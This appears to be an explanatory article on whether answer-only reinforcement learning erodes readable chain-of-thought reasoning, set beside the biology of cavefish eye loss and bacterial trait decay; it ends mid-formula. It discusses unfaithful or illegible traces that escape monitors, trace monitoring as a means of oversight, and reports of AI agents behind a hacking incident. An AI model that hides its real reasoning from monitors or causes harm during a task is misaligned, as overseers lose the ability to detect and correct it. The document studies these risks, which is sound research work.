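# Does rewarding only answers erode readable reasoning? Relaxed selection and the chain of thought

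## What is outcome-only reinforcement, and what could a reasoning trace lose under it?

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a large language model writes before its final answer. A model asked to add the primes below 20 might list them, add them in pairs, check the total, and then write "77". Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write long chains of thought before they answer or act.

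Outcome-only reinforcement is one way to train reasoning models. The model attempts a problem, a checker compares its final answer with a known solution or runs its program against tests, and the reward depends only on the result. Researchers usually call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning trace, or whether the trace shows how the model actually reached its answer. Many biological traits, such as the eyes of cavefish, decayed once they stopped affecting survival, and readable reasoning might decay under this kind of training for a similar reason.

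### The stages of training

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of mostly human text. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective mix, often heavy in mathematics, code and worked solutions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, which may include whole traces. Reinforcement learning comes last, when the model learns from its own attempts. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes it as common practice to fine-tune on long traces and then apply outcome-only reinforcement.

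*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, shows how much data fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can use. DeepSeek trained a coding model further on mathematics, fine-tuned it on 776,000 worked problems, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions.

During pretraining and fine-tuning, the model is trained to predict every token of the example text, so if it drifts towards invented shorthand, it is penalized at the word where it drifts. During outcome-only reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, and an odd word lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer.

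### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this last stage. The "policy" is the model being trained. One step of GRPO works as follows.

Take a single mathematics problem and let the model attempt it eight times. (The DeepSeek team used 64 attempts per question.) Two attempts end in the right answer and get a reward of 1; the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The algorithm now computes an advantage for each attempt, meaning how much better it scored than the average attempt at the same problem:

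advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Each right attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these values. A clipping rule limits the size of each update.

Suppose that one of the two right attempts is a tidy derivation and the other is a string of half-words with a digression about the weather. Every token of both gets the same +1.73. *FIPO* (2026), a paper on an alternative algorithm, points out that GRPO gives every step uniform credit regardless of what it contributed. The digression is reinforced this time by luck. If digressions are equally common in right and wrong attempts, the positive and negative updates cancel on average over many problems. Only features that tend to accompany success grow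 systematically, a relation that evolutionary theory expresses as a covariance rule. A feature of style with no bearing on the answer is therefore under zero average pressure and changes only by chance.

If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and there is no pressure on anything. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, so the model learns almost nothing from a group with nearly uniform scores.

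Training often includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which lowers the objective as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning. The penalty applies to the tokens of the trace as well as the answer, so it keeps the trace close to its original style. How close depends on settings such as the penalty's weight and whether the reference is updated. *DeepSeekMath* used a weight of 0.04 and, in an iterative variant, replaced the reference with the current model at the start of each round. The penalty does little to prevent slow drift when the reference changes along with the model.

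A length penalty reduces the reward for longer traces, usually to save computation. The reward is then no longer strictly outcome-only, because it also depends on the trace's length, though still not on its content. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty and had another model grade its traces from 0 to 4 on whether they were understandable and complete. On a set of hard science questions, the average grade fell from 3.79 to 3.48 in 200 training steps. This modest fall is poor evidence about neglect, because the penalty directly discourages long, explicit traces. In biology too, losing a trait because selection no longer maintains it is a different process from losing it because selection acts against it.

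### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

"Readable reasoning" runs together several properties that can fail separately.

Legibility is how easily a human or another model can read and follow a trace. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade it from 0 (gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). The grade doesn't depend on correctness, so even a confused trace full of dead ends can earn a 4. They use a separate scale for coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need.

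Faithfulness is the extent to which a trace reports what actually produced the answer. Nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to check this directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), for instance, a second model sees the first model's trace and answer for one question, then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful trace should make this prediction easier.

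Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect the behaviour that matters, such as cheating on a test. It depends on both the reader and the text. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, measures it by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of harmless cases it lets through, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

A reasoning trace can be legible without being faithful. In an invented example, a model answers a multiple-choice question about which gas a reaction releases, and the prompt mentions that a professor favours option C. The model balances the equation in clear sentences and arrives at C. Without the remark, it answers B. Anyone can follow the trace, but it omits the remark that decided the answer, so a monitor looking for undue influence would find nothing in it.

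A trace can also be faithful but illegible. Suppose a model has to find a day when five people are all free to meet. Its trace reads "kel 4/2 vint, vint, tam hold 3", and it answers Thursday. Cutting the trace after the second word changes the answer to Monday, and replacing "tam" with another syllable changes it to Friday. If each syllable stands for a real step, such as ruling out a day, in a shorthand that arose during training, then the trace is faithful, and a reader with the key could reconstruct the whole argument. Without the key, the trace is almost illegible.

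The cutting and swapping in that example measure causal importance, which is how much the answer changes when someone shortens or alters the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) describe the same two failures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*: traces that an outsider can check but that don't affect the answer, and traces that affect the answer but are too vague to check. A causally important trace can still be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model may need the extra computation it performs while writing tokens even though the tokens do not reflect that computation. In that case, deleting the tokens would change the answer even though reading them would not help explain it.

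Monitorability failed on its own in one real case. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. One trace argued, in plain technical English, that null characters in a string would cause a memory overflow. The jury accepted this argument, but two human reviewers rejected it as technically wrong. Across 59 test cases, the jury matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 53%. More legible prose would not have helped, because the jury already had everything it needed and judged badly.

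### The relaxed-selection hypothesis

Relaxed selection is the weakening or removal of a selection pressure that used to maintain a trait. While a trait matters for survival, animals with damaged versions of the relevant genes leave fewer offspring, so the damage stays rare. Once the trait stops mattering, the damage no longer reduces the number of offspring and can spread by chance, even if nothing selects against the trait. Random change mostly degrades a complicated trait because there are far more ways to break it than to improve it.

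In the comparison with language models, readable writing is the trait, and imitation of human text in pretraining and fine-tuning is the pressure that maintained it. Some researchers in the field think of training as selection among traits. For example, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) asks which training pressures make particular model traits more common. For reasoning traces, the hypothesis is that if the reward does not depend on how a trace reads, readability should decay as training continues, unless something else maintains it.

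The last clause qualifies the hypothesis but could also make it untestable, because anyone could explain away a trace that stayed readable by supposing some unknown force that kept it so. The maintaining forces therefore need to be named beforehand. The KL penalty is an obvious candidate. Ordinary language may also help a model reach right answers, in which case the reward protects it indirectly. And because the same weights produce both traces and final answers, pressure to write clear answers may also keep the traces readable. The hypothesis fails if a long outcome-only run with these forces removed, or shown to be weak, leaves legibility unchanged. It would also be in doubt if legibility declined only where something in the reward, such as a length penalty, worked against readable text. Some researchers expect improvement instead. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, for example, is subtitled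 *How RLVR Spontaneously Aligns Reasoning*.

Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, comes closest to a formal version of the hypothesis. He proves that outcome-only reinforcement permits unbounded drift away from standard language and that supervised fine-tuning does not. The proof leaves open whether a given model will drift, or how fast. In his experiments, drift arose specifically on novel reasoning tasks, where the starting model could not already produce the target behaviour. This is a little awkward for the simplest form of the hypothesis, which would seem to apply equally to familiar tasks. However, most attempts at familiar tasks succeed, so the advantages shrink towards zero and the model changes little.

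### Why oversight depends on readable traces

The best-known statement of the worry is a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). In it, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute argued that readable traces offer an unusual safety opportunity. An automated monitor can read what a model writes before it acts and flag signs of an intent to misbehave. The developer can then block or replace the action, or look closer.

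They gave two reasons to expect this to work. Models often reason in the open even when they don't need to, and on hard tasks they have to. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the text already written, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the trace. The second reason guarantees only that the information is there, not that people can read it, because a model could in principle use words with private meanings. For readability, Korbak and colleagues rely on something less certain, a habit of using language roughly as people do, which models pick up in pretraining. Relaxed selection would erode this habit.

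They list drift from legible reasoning, as developers scale up reinforcement learning, among the threats to monitorability. When reinforcement learning relied on human feedback, they argue, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had written or judged. Outcome-based training lacks that property and "might no longer incentivise legibility", especially when it uses much more computing power. They present this as a risk, supported by some earlier research on language drift, and do not claim to have observed it in the leading models of the time.

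The same paper also gives a reason to favour outcome-only rewards. If the trace is not rewarded, a model gains nothing by making it look innocent, and the trace may show intentions that training would have punished in a final answer. After OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded traces while training several models, it said that it still aims to avoid doing so. Leaving traces ungraded may keep them candid but remove what kept them legible, and a developer who intervenes to keep them legible risks making them less candid.

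By late 2026 this had become a practical concern. After OpenAI's agents were behind a hacking incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, the company said that trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. In September, as Davies and Bearman recount, OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its new model GPT-6 Astra. Relaxed selection is only one possible explanation for such a decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes let models reason more without any trace, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what its trace contains. Either change can make a trace less useful to a monitor without making it harder to read. Google DeepMind describes its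 Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but says the model's traces are still legible.

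## Why do cavefish lose their eyes, and how do biologists tell the causes apart?

The loss of eyes in cave animals is biology's best-known case of a decline with several possible causes. Hundreds and probably thousands of lineages, from flatworms to salamanders, have lost eyes and pigment underground. Darwin could not see how a useless eye would harm an animal living in darkness, so he wrote in *On the Origin of Species*: "I attribute their loss wholly to disuse". Later biologists have been less sure. An eye can disappear because natural selection no longer maintains it, because it uses too much energy, or as a side effect of some other change, and the blind fish looks much the same in each case.

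### Three routes to a lost trait

Mutation accumulation is the explanation closest to Darwin's idea of disuse. In a dark cave, copying errors in the genes that build an eye no longer reduce the number of offspring a fish has. A damaged copy of a gene then becomes more common or rarer by chance, which biologists call genetic drift, and occasionally a damaged copy replaces the working one in the whole population.

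A population of N fish carries 2N copies of each gene. If each copy breaks with probability u per generation, 2Nu newly broken copies appear every generation. Each has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually spreading to the whole population, because no copy has an advantage. Harmless damage therefore builds up at a rate of 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u, whatever the population size, and a higher mutation rate should speed up the loss in proportion.

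Selection can also favor smaller eyes because they use less energy. If an eye provides no benefit, fish with smaller eyes have more energy left for growth and eggs. Variants that shrink the eye then spread, and they can do so far faster than they would by drift.

The last cause is pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits. A variant might enlarge the jaw and stunt the eye. If a larger jaw helps the fish feed in the dark, the variant spreads and the eye shrinks, even if having eyes did the fish no harm. Hitchhiking has a similar result without a shared gene. A damaging variant sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome, so fish inherit the two together.

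Only mutation accumulation is relaxed selection in the strict sense. Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, contrast relaxed selection with reversed selection, in which animals with the trait now do worse than animals without it. An eye that wastes energy is under reversed selection. In pleiotropy, selection favours some other trait and the eye is lost as a side effect. Relaxation still matters in both cases because it removes the selection that preserved eyes. A river fish that saved energy by going blind would soon starve or be eaten.

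Arthropod species that have stopped reproducing sexually show the difference between reversed and relaxed selection. According to Rayner and colleagues, these species appear to lose female sexual traits more than male ones. The female traits probably reduce fitness, so selection acts against them. Males are rare or father no offspring, so their traits are nearly neutral and persist. A trait can also pass from reversed to relaxed selection once selection has shrunk it so much that what remains does too little harm to matter.

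### The direction of genetic effects

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small freshwater fish. Its river populations have eyes and pigment, while populations in at least 30 caves are blind and pale. The two forms can still interbreed, so geneticists can breed hybrids with different mixes of cave and river DNA and see which pieces affect the eye.

Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007), in *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*, crossed river fish with fish from the Pachón cave and bred 539 second-generation hybrids, each with its own mixture of the two genomes. They looked for stretches of chromosome where cave DNA was associated with a physical difference. They found 12 that affected the size of the eye or its lens, and at all 12 the cave version made it smaller. They also found 13 that affected the number of pigment cells. The cave version lowered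 the number at eight of these and raised it at five.

Under drift, a variant's effect on the eye does not influence whether it spreads, so some variants that enlarge the eye should have become established in the cave along with those that shrink it. The pigment results suggest that this kind of mix occurred for pigment. Under selection against eyes, only variants that shrink the eye would have become established. Protas and colleagues concluded that selection reduced the eyes, while pigment declined mainly through drift or pleiotropy.

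The strength of this argument depends on which mutations arise in the first place. If a new mutation were as likely to enlarge an eye as to shrink it, drift would produce 12 reductions out of 12 only once in 4,096 tries. But most mutations that damage an eye probably shrink it. If nine mutations in ten did so, drift alone would produce all 12 reductions 28% of the time. In *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, a review of the dispute, Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) object on these grounds that the contrast between eyes and pigment may reflect the kinds of mutation that occur rather than the process that spread them.

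Pigment serves as a control only if mutations reduce both traits about equally often, and an eye may be easier to damage because its many parts have to fit together. The sample is also small. The contrast between 12 to 0 and 8 to 5 has a P value of 0.039, but if one of the five pigment-raising stretches had lowered pigment instead, it would have been about 0.10. The mixed pigment results could also have arisen without drift, since *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism* links extra pigment in hybrids to the loss of vision itself. The uniform direction of the eye results is decent evidence for selection on eyes, but it isn't conclusive on its own.

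### What an eye costs

Selection can act against eyes only if they are a burden. Earlier biologists doubted that they were, partly because cavefish embryos still begin to build eyes that later degenerate. Protas and colleagues replied that the burden comes from running an eye rather than making one. The retina is among the most energy-intensive tissues in a vertebrate, and it consumes about 50% more oxygen in the dark than in the light. It also sheds and rebuilds a tenth of its light-sensing discs every day.

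Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, measured how much energy vision uses in the eyed form of the species. They counted both the eyes and the optic tectum, the part of the brain that handles signals from them. Vision used 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram one, since eyes and brain make up less of the body as a fish grows. A blind cavefish would therefore save the largest share of its energy when young.

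The energy that eyes use reduces a cavefish's number of offspring only when food is short. Charles Breder, who observed these fish in their caves in the mid-twentieth century, doubted that they went hungry. Culver and colleagues note that few researchers have measured the food supply directly, and that conditions may have been different when the fish first entered the caves. They also point out that darkness makes food harder to find even where it is plentiful. Laboratory comparisons have not supported the energy explanation, since one found no difference in survival between blind and sighted fish in either light or darkness.

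### Jaws, taste buds and a shared signal

The best-known argument for pleiotropy concerns *sonic hedgehog*, a gene whose protein guides the growth of jaws, teeth and taste buds in the embryo. In cavefish embryos the gene is active over a wider area than in river fish. In 2004, Yoshiyuki Yamamoto and colleagues raised the activity of hedgehog genes on one side of river-fish embryos, which suppressed eye development on that side.

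In their 2009 study, changing the same hedgehog signal early in development also changed jaw size and the number of taste buds, and both traits were related to eye size in hybrids between cave and river fish. Culver and colleagues consider the most direct evidence of pleiotropy to be a river fish with a heat-sensitive extra copy of the gene, in which the signal caused eye degeneration or extra taste buds, depending on the temperature. If cave life favoured fish that could taste and grasp food better, stronger hedgehog signalling would have spread for that reason, with eye loss as a side effect.

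These experiments show that the signal can shrink an eye, but the hybrids studied by Protas and colleagues cast doubt on whether it did so in the caves. Six of the 12 stretches of DNA that affected eye size overlapped with stretches affecting jaws, teeth or taste buds, but the other six accounted for more of the variation in eye size (23% against 9%). None of the 12 lay near the hedgehog genes the team mapped. Eye size also had no significant correlation with jaw length or taste-bud number, which is hard to reconcile with the relationship that Yamamoto's group reported. Culver and colleagues add that nobody knows whether natural levels of the signal are high enough to produce the differences. Hedgehog probably explains at most part of the eye loss.

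A second proposal concerns vibration attraction, the habit of swimming towards a vibrating object in the water, which helps fish strike at prey in the dark. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression in blind cavefish* reports a genetic correlation in hybrids between this habit, small eyes, and the number of touch-sensitive organs in the eye socket. It concludes that selection for the habit led to the loss of the eyes, through pleiotropy or hitchhiking.

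A rebuttal, *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish may facilitate the evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors*, reversed the earlier paper's title. On one chromosome, the peaks for the two traits are too far apart for a single gene to explain both, or even for effective hitchhiking. The order of events is also a problem, because the sensory receptors sit in the eye socket, which was not empty until the eye had gone. The rebuttal also argues that pleiotropy, like drift, should produce mixed directions of effect, which the eye results lack. This point is weaker, because a single pathway that always enlarged jaws and shrank eyes would also produce a uniform direction.

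In *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae are independent from eye loss* (2014), Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues tested directly whether eye loss helps the fish catch prey. Young hybrids with reduced eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark than the other hybrids.

The evidence for pleiotropy is firmer for albinism. Broken versions of the gene *oca2* remove the dark pigment melanin in several cave populations. When researchers disabled the gene in river fish, the fish turned albino and slept less. Population genetics suggests that selection favoured the broken versions in several caves. Less sleep might leave more time for feeding, though nobody has yet shown that sleeping less helps fish in caves.

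### Immigrants from the surface

Floods and underground streams carry river fish with working eye genes into caves. In *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) asked how strong selection must be to keep a cave population blind despite this influx.

They begin with a single gene that has a working and a blinding version. In each generation, selection acts on the young fish, a fraction m of the adults arrive from the surface, and each working copy turns into a blinding one with probability u. The blinding version has frequency Q in the river and q in the cave. With no selection at all, q settles very close to

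q = (mQ + u) ÷ (m + u)

Cartwright and colleagues took u as one in a million and Q as 1%. Estimates of immigration into these caves run from one adult in 10,000 per generation to one in 100. At the lower rate, the formula gives a q of about 2%, so nearly every fish in the cave can see. Immigration would have to fall to about one fish in a million for the blinding version to make up half the gene pool by mutation alone. Since the caves hold effective populations of roughly 400 to 1,400 fish, that rate would mean almost complete isolation.

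They then add selection and spread blindness over 12 genes of equal effect, to match the 12 stretches in the hybrid study. For the blinding versions to become the majority, a fish that carries only those versions needs a reproductive advantage greater than about 4 × 12 × m, or 48 times the immigration rate. That is about 0.5% at the lowest estimate of immigration and about 50% at the highest. For the blinding versions to reach 90%, the advantage has to be five times as large. Computer simulations of small populations, where drift is stronger, gave broadly similar results.

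These are large advantages, though biologists have measured comparable ones in other wild species. They also make the laboratory result more puzzling, because the survival experiment should have been able to detect a difference this large. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that sighted fish may swim towards light and leave the cave. Their departure would leave a blind population just as their deaths would, but a survival test in a tank would not detect it. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations because s combines energy saved, better feeding and departures in one number. It does make a purely neutral explanation very hard to defend for caves with regular immigration.

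Genomic evidence also suggests that selection contributed to eye loss. When a useful variant spreads quickly, it carries neighbouring DNA with it and leaves a stretch with little variation, known as a selective sweep. Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, sequenced 248 fish from 18 caves and eight surface sites. The species had colonised caves at least twice, from separate river stocks. Sweeps covered about 21% of the genome in cave populations and 14% in river populations. Genes for eye development and light detection were overrepresented among the genes swept only in caves.

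The variants in those sweeps dated from about 150,000 to 190,000 generations ago, close to the estimated time of cave entry, and variants for lost traits were similar in age to those for improved ones. A population crash can leave a genetic pattern like that of a sweep, so the team modelled each population's history. The excess of sweeps in cave populations remained when they assumed the same history for every population. A sweep at an eye gene could still have occurred either because the eye itself was a disadvantage or because the variant had a useful effect on another trait (pleiotropy).

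If relaxed selection had removed the eyes, many of the genes used only in eyes should be broken. *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates* reports many such broken genes in other blind cavefishes, but earlier work on the Mexican species had found none. A later search of 47 Mexican cavefish genomes, *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles*, found probably broken versions of only four vision genes. The Mexican species therefore seems to have lost its eyes while most of its eye genes were still intact.

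The amblyopsid cavefishes of eastern North America are much older. In *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes*, Brownstein, Policarpo and colleagues (2025) infer that the fishes' vision genes decayed over millions of years, after their ancestors moved into caves at least four separate times. Relaxed selection is easiest to see in these genes, which were no longer needed to build eyes.

Few specialists now think eye loss has a single cause. In *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, Rétaux and Casane (2013) concluded that drift, direct selection and indirect selection all contributed. Culver and colleagues call the choice between selection and neutral mutation a false dichotomy. For the Mexican cavefish, the evidence favours selection as the main cause, but biologists still disagree about what it acted on.

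### Bacteria that no longer needed most foods

Biologists can't rerun the history of a cave with a different mutation rate, but they can come close with bacteria. In Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* have grown on glucose for tens of thousands of generations. Each day, the researchers move one hundredth of each culture into fresh medium. The ancestor could also live on many other foods, and those abilities have gone unused since the experiment began.

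In 2000, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported that the lines had lost many abilities over the first 20,000 generations, as measured by respiration on 95 carbon sources. As Cooper (2014) recounts in *The Origins of Specialization*, a surprising number of the losses were common to several lines. They also came early, when the bacteria were adapting to glucose fastest. Some lines had become mutators, with DNA repair defects that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold, yet they had not lost significantly more abilities. These findings pointed to pleiotropy, in which the mutations that helped on glucose also harmed other abilities.

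Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test on the same populations at 20,000 and 50,000 generations and got a similar pattern. But respiration had also fallen on glucose, the one food on which the bacteria had certainly improved. Their competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70% at 20,000 generations. The respiration test was therefore a poor guide to growth, so Leiby and Marx measured growth rates directly, mostly on foods where the earlier work had found parallel losses. Each case below compares one line with the ancestor on one food.

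| Lines | 20,000 generations: faster / slower | 50,000 generations: faster / slower |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutation rate | 118 / 58 | 80 / 52 |
| Mutators | 47 / 41 | 39 / 115 |

At 20,000 generations, both groups had gained more than they had lost, so adaptation to glucose had often helped on other foods. By 50,000 generations, only the mutators had declined on most foods. This reversed the conclusion reached in 2000 about the mutators. Their losses came mainly from mutation accumulation, which took more time and a better test to detect.

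A second experiment tested the mechanism. By generation 40,000, one mutator line had collected 627 single-letter mutations, 513 of which altered a protein. At the ancestral rate of about one mutation per thousand generations, it would have collected about 40. Many protein-altering mutations make proteins less stable, and lower temperatures should partly offset this. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, the mutators from generation 50,000 improved relative to the ancestor in 98 cases and worsened in 37. The ordinary lines improved in 56 cases and worsened in 57. Mutators from generation 20,000 did not show the effect, so it came from accumulated damage rather than the repair defect itself.

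Abilities that depend on more DNA were expected to decay further because they offer a larger target for mutation, but the size of the target did not predict the size of the loss. The ability to use some foods also declined in almost every line, and the ability to use others in almost none, a pattern that random damage alone would be less likely to produce. Cooper, reviewing the new results, accepted that an absence of selection had turned the mutators into glucose specialists, but still thought pleiotropy contributed to some of the early losses. Even after 50,000 generations of disuse, the lines with ordinary mutation rates had more gains than losses.

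### Bacteria that stopped making spores

*Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, survives starvation by turning into a tough, dormant spore. This process, called sporulation, requires many genes, and whole families of related bacteria have lost the ability. In 2007, Heather Maughan and colleagues analysed five laboratory populations that had spent 6,000 generations in conditions where spores were useless. Neutral mutations were enough to explain the loss of sporulation in four of them. The team found evidence that selection had contributed to the loss in only one.

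A cell that never makes spores avoids nearly all the energy use of sporulation, even if it keeps the genes, so the large amount of energy needed to make a spore is not in itself a reason to suspect reversed selection. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* (Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon, 2026) calculates that making a spore and reviving it takes about 9.2 billion molecules of ATP, which cells use for energy. That is roughly a tenth of the cell's energy budget. A cell that leaves the genes switched off only has to copy the unused DNA each time it divides, which by the paper's figures takes about 100,000 ATP for a gene of 1,000 letters.

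They asked whether selection could detect so small a saving. Mutation can disable a gene by changing a letter, which saves nothing, or remove it by deletion, which saves the cost of copying. Letter changes are the commoner of the two, at 3.35 against 1.2 per ten billion sites per generation. The rate at which deletions take over a population, relative to neutral letter changes, is

[2Nₑs ÷ (1 − e^(−2Nₑs))] × (deletion rate ÷ letter-change rate)

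where s is the advantage gained from the deletion and Nₑ is the effective population size. If s is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the ratio is about 0.36, so neutral damage wins. Selection has to make a deletion nearly three times as likely to spread before the balance tips. With published population sizes, Karakoç and colleagues found that this happens for deletions of about 1,000 letters, the length of a typical gene.

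This is a calculation from measured rates, and nobody observed the deletions spreading. It is compatible with the 2007 result, because a tiny advantage can matter in vast natural populations over long periods yet be undetectable in a laboratory over 6,000 generations. But it makes relaxed selection harder to distinguish from reversed selection, because even a trait that an organism never uses may slightly reduce its fitness.

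### Signs that separate the causes

Biologists tell the causes apart mainly by checking whether independent lineages lose the same traits, when the losses occur, and whether a higher mutation rate speeds them up. Where crosses are possible, they also check the direction of genetic effects.

| Sign | Mutation accumulation | Selection against upkeep | Pleiotropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lines | Scattered losses | Parallel losses | Parallel where lines adapt in the same way |
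| Timing | Gradual and roughly steady | Early if the cost is large | Early, while adaptation is fastest |
| Higher mutation rate | Faster loss, in proportion | Little change, unless helpful mutations are scarce | Little change, unless helpful mutations are scarce |
| Direction of genetic effects | Mixed, unless most mutations damage the trait | Uniform | Either, depending on the genes involved |

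Parallel change is the easiest sign to misread. The *E. coli* mutators ended up with similar losses because so much had broken in each. In the 2023 genome study by Moran and colleagues, the genes that had changed repeatedly in separate cave lineages were longer than average, so part of the repetition arose because mutations are more likely to land in longer genes. A faulty measurement can also create apparent parallels, as the respiration test did.

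The timing of a loss helps identify its cause only if there is also a record of adaptation. A loss that slows as adaptation slows suggests a side effect of adaptation, while one that continues at the same pace after adaptation levels off suggests relaxed selection. Comparing mutation rates is the most direct test of relaxed selection, but the difference can take many generations to show. The mutators were barely distinguishable at 20,000 generations and clearly so at 50,000.

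Selection drives the loss both when a trait is itself a disadvantage and when pleiotropy has damaged it, so none of these signs reliably distinguishes the two cases. To tell them apart, biologists have to separate the traits, for example by breeding hybrids with small eyes and ordinary jaws and testing whether they still do better in the dark.

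## How fast do unused traits decay, and why do some persist?

A population can keep a useless trait for hundreds of thousands of generations if only accumulating mutations erode it. It loses the trait much sooner if the trait lowers fitness, and may never lose it if the same genes have another use. How fast a trait disappears is therefore evidence about why it disappeared, but only if we know roughly how long mutations alone would take to erode it.

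### The arithmetic of neutral decay

As the last section showed, broken copies of an unused gene replace the working version at the mutation rate, u per generation, whatever the population size. The probability that the gene still works after t generations is

P(t) = e^(−ut)

which is the curve of radioactive decay. If u is 0.000001, the half-life is ln 2 ÷ u, or about 693,000 generations. A trait that any of ten such genes can break decays ten times as fast, with a half-life of about 69,000 generations. Biologists call the amount of DNA in which a mutation could damage a trait its mutational target size. An organ that needs hundreds of genes has a large target, and a trait that depends on one enzyme has a small one.

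The formula gives the wait for the decisive mutation to appear. That mutation then takes about 4N generations to spread through the population by chance, where N is the effective population size (the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift). If N is 10,000, this adds about 40,000 generations, which hardly matters for the single gene but is a long delay for the ten-gene trait.

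In mammals, the tooth enamel gene *ENAM* decays at the neutral rate once it stops working. *Molecular Tooth Decay* describes an analysis in which Meredith and colleagues compared the rate of mutations that alter the protein with the rate of those that don't. A ratio of 1 means that selection has no effect on changes to the protein, and a lower ratio means that it removes many of them. The ratio was 0.51 in lineages with a working gene and 1.02 in lineages where the gene had already broken. No lineage in the study regained enamel.

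### Measuring the damage in mice

Decay this slow is hard to observe directly in a mammal. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues reported the first replicated attempt, which took about seven years, in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* (2024). They bred 55 lines of laboratory mice by mating brothers with sisters for 21 generations, and picked the parents at random to minimize selection. They also froze embryos at the start and revived them when the lines reached generation 16, so that they could compare mice with almost no accumulated mutations to mice from the lines, in the same rooms at the same time.

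The mutated lines had litters 3.6% smaller than those of the mice revived from frozen embryos, even though litter size rose by 13.5% during the experiment. Something in the environment had improved and hidden the damage from mutations. Without the revived mice for comparison, the mutations would have seemed to increase litter size. Tail length fell by 5.0% over the experiment, but the gap from the revived mice was only 1.1%, so most of the fall was environmental too.

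The difference in litter size averages about 0.22% per generation over 16 generations, with a confidence interval from a loss of roughly 0.7% to no loss. The declines in body weight and tail length were statistically clearer, at between 0.04% and 0.3% per generation. Relative to each trait's average, new mutations produced almost 40 times as much variance in litter size as in tail length, probably because fewer sites in the genome affect tail length when they mutate.

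Chebib and colleagues extended the result to humans, whose mutation rate is nearly twice as high, and calculated that fitness might fall by about 3% in 200 years if medicine and comfort had removed selection entirely. They expect the real figure to be much smaller, partly because selection still operates in every human population. Even a little selection can greatly reduce the loss. In earlier experiments with nematode worms, fitness fell by about 0.1% per generation in the smallest lines, but the decline essentially disappeared in populations of only ten worms. Most of the damage came from severely harmful mutations, which selection removes even from a tiny population.

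These experiments relaxed selection on the whole animal. When a trait goes unused in the wild, selection continues on the animal's other traits, so it can still remove a mutation that breaks the unused trait if that mutation also harms a useful one.

### When a small cost overrides drift

Suppose that an animal without the trait has a small reproductive advantage, s. Relative to neutral decay, the loss speeds up by a factor of

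2Ns ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ns))

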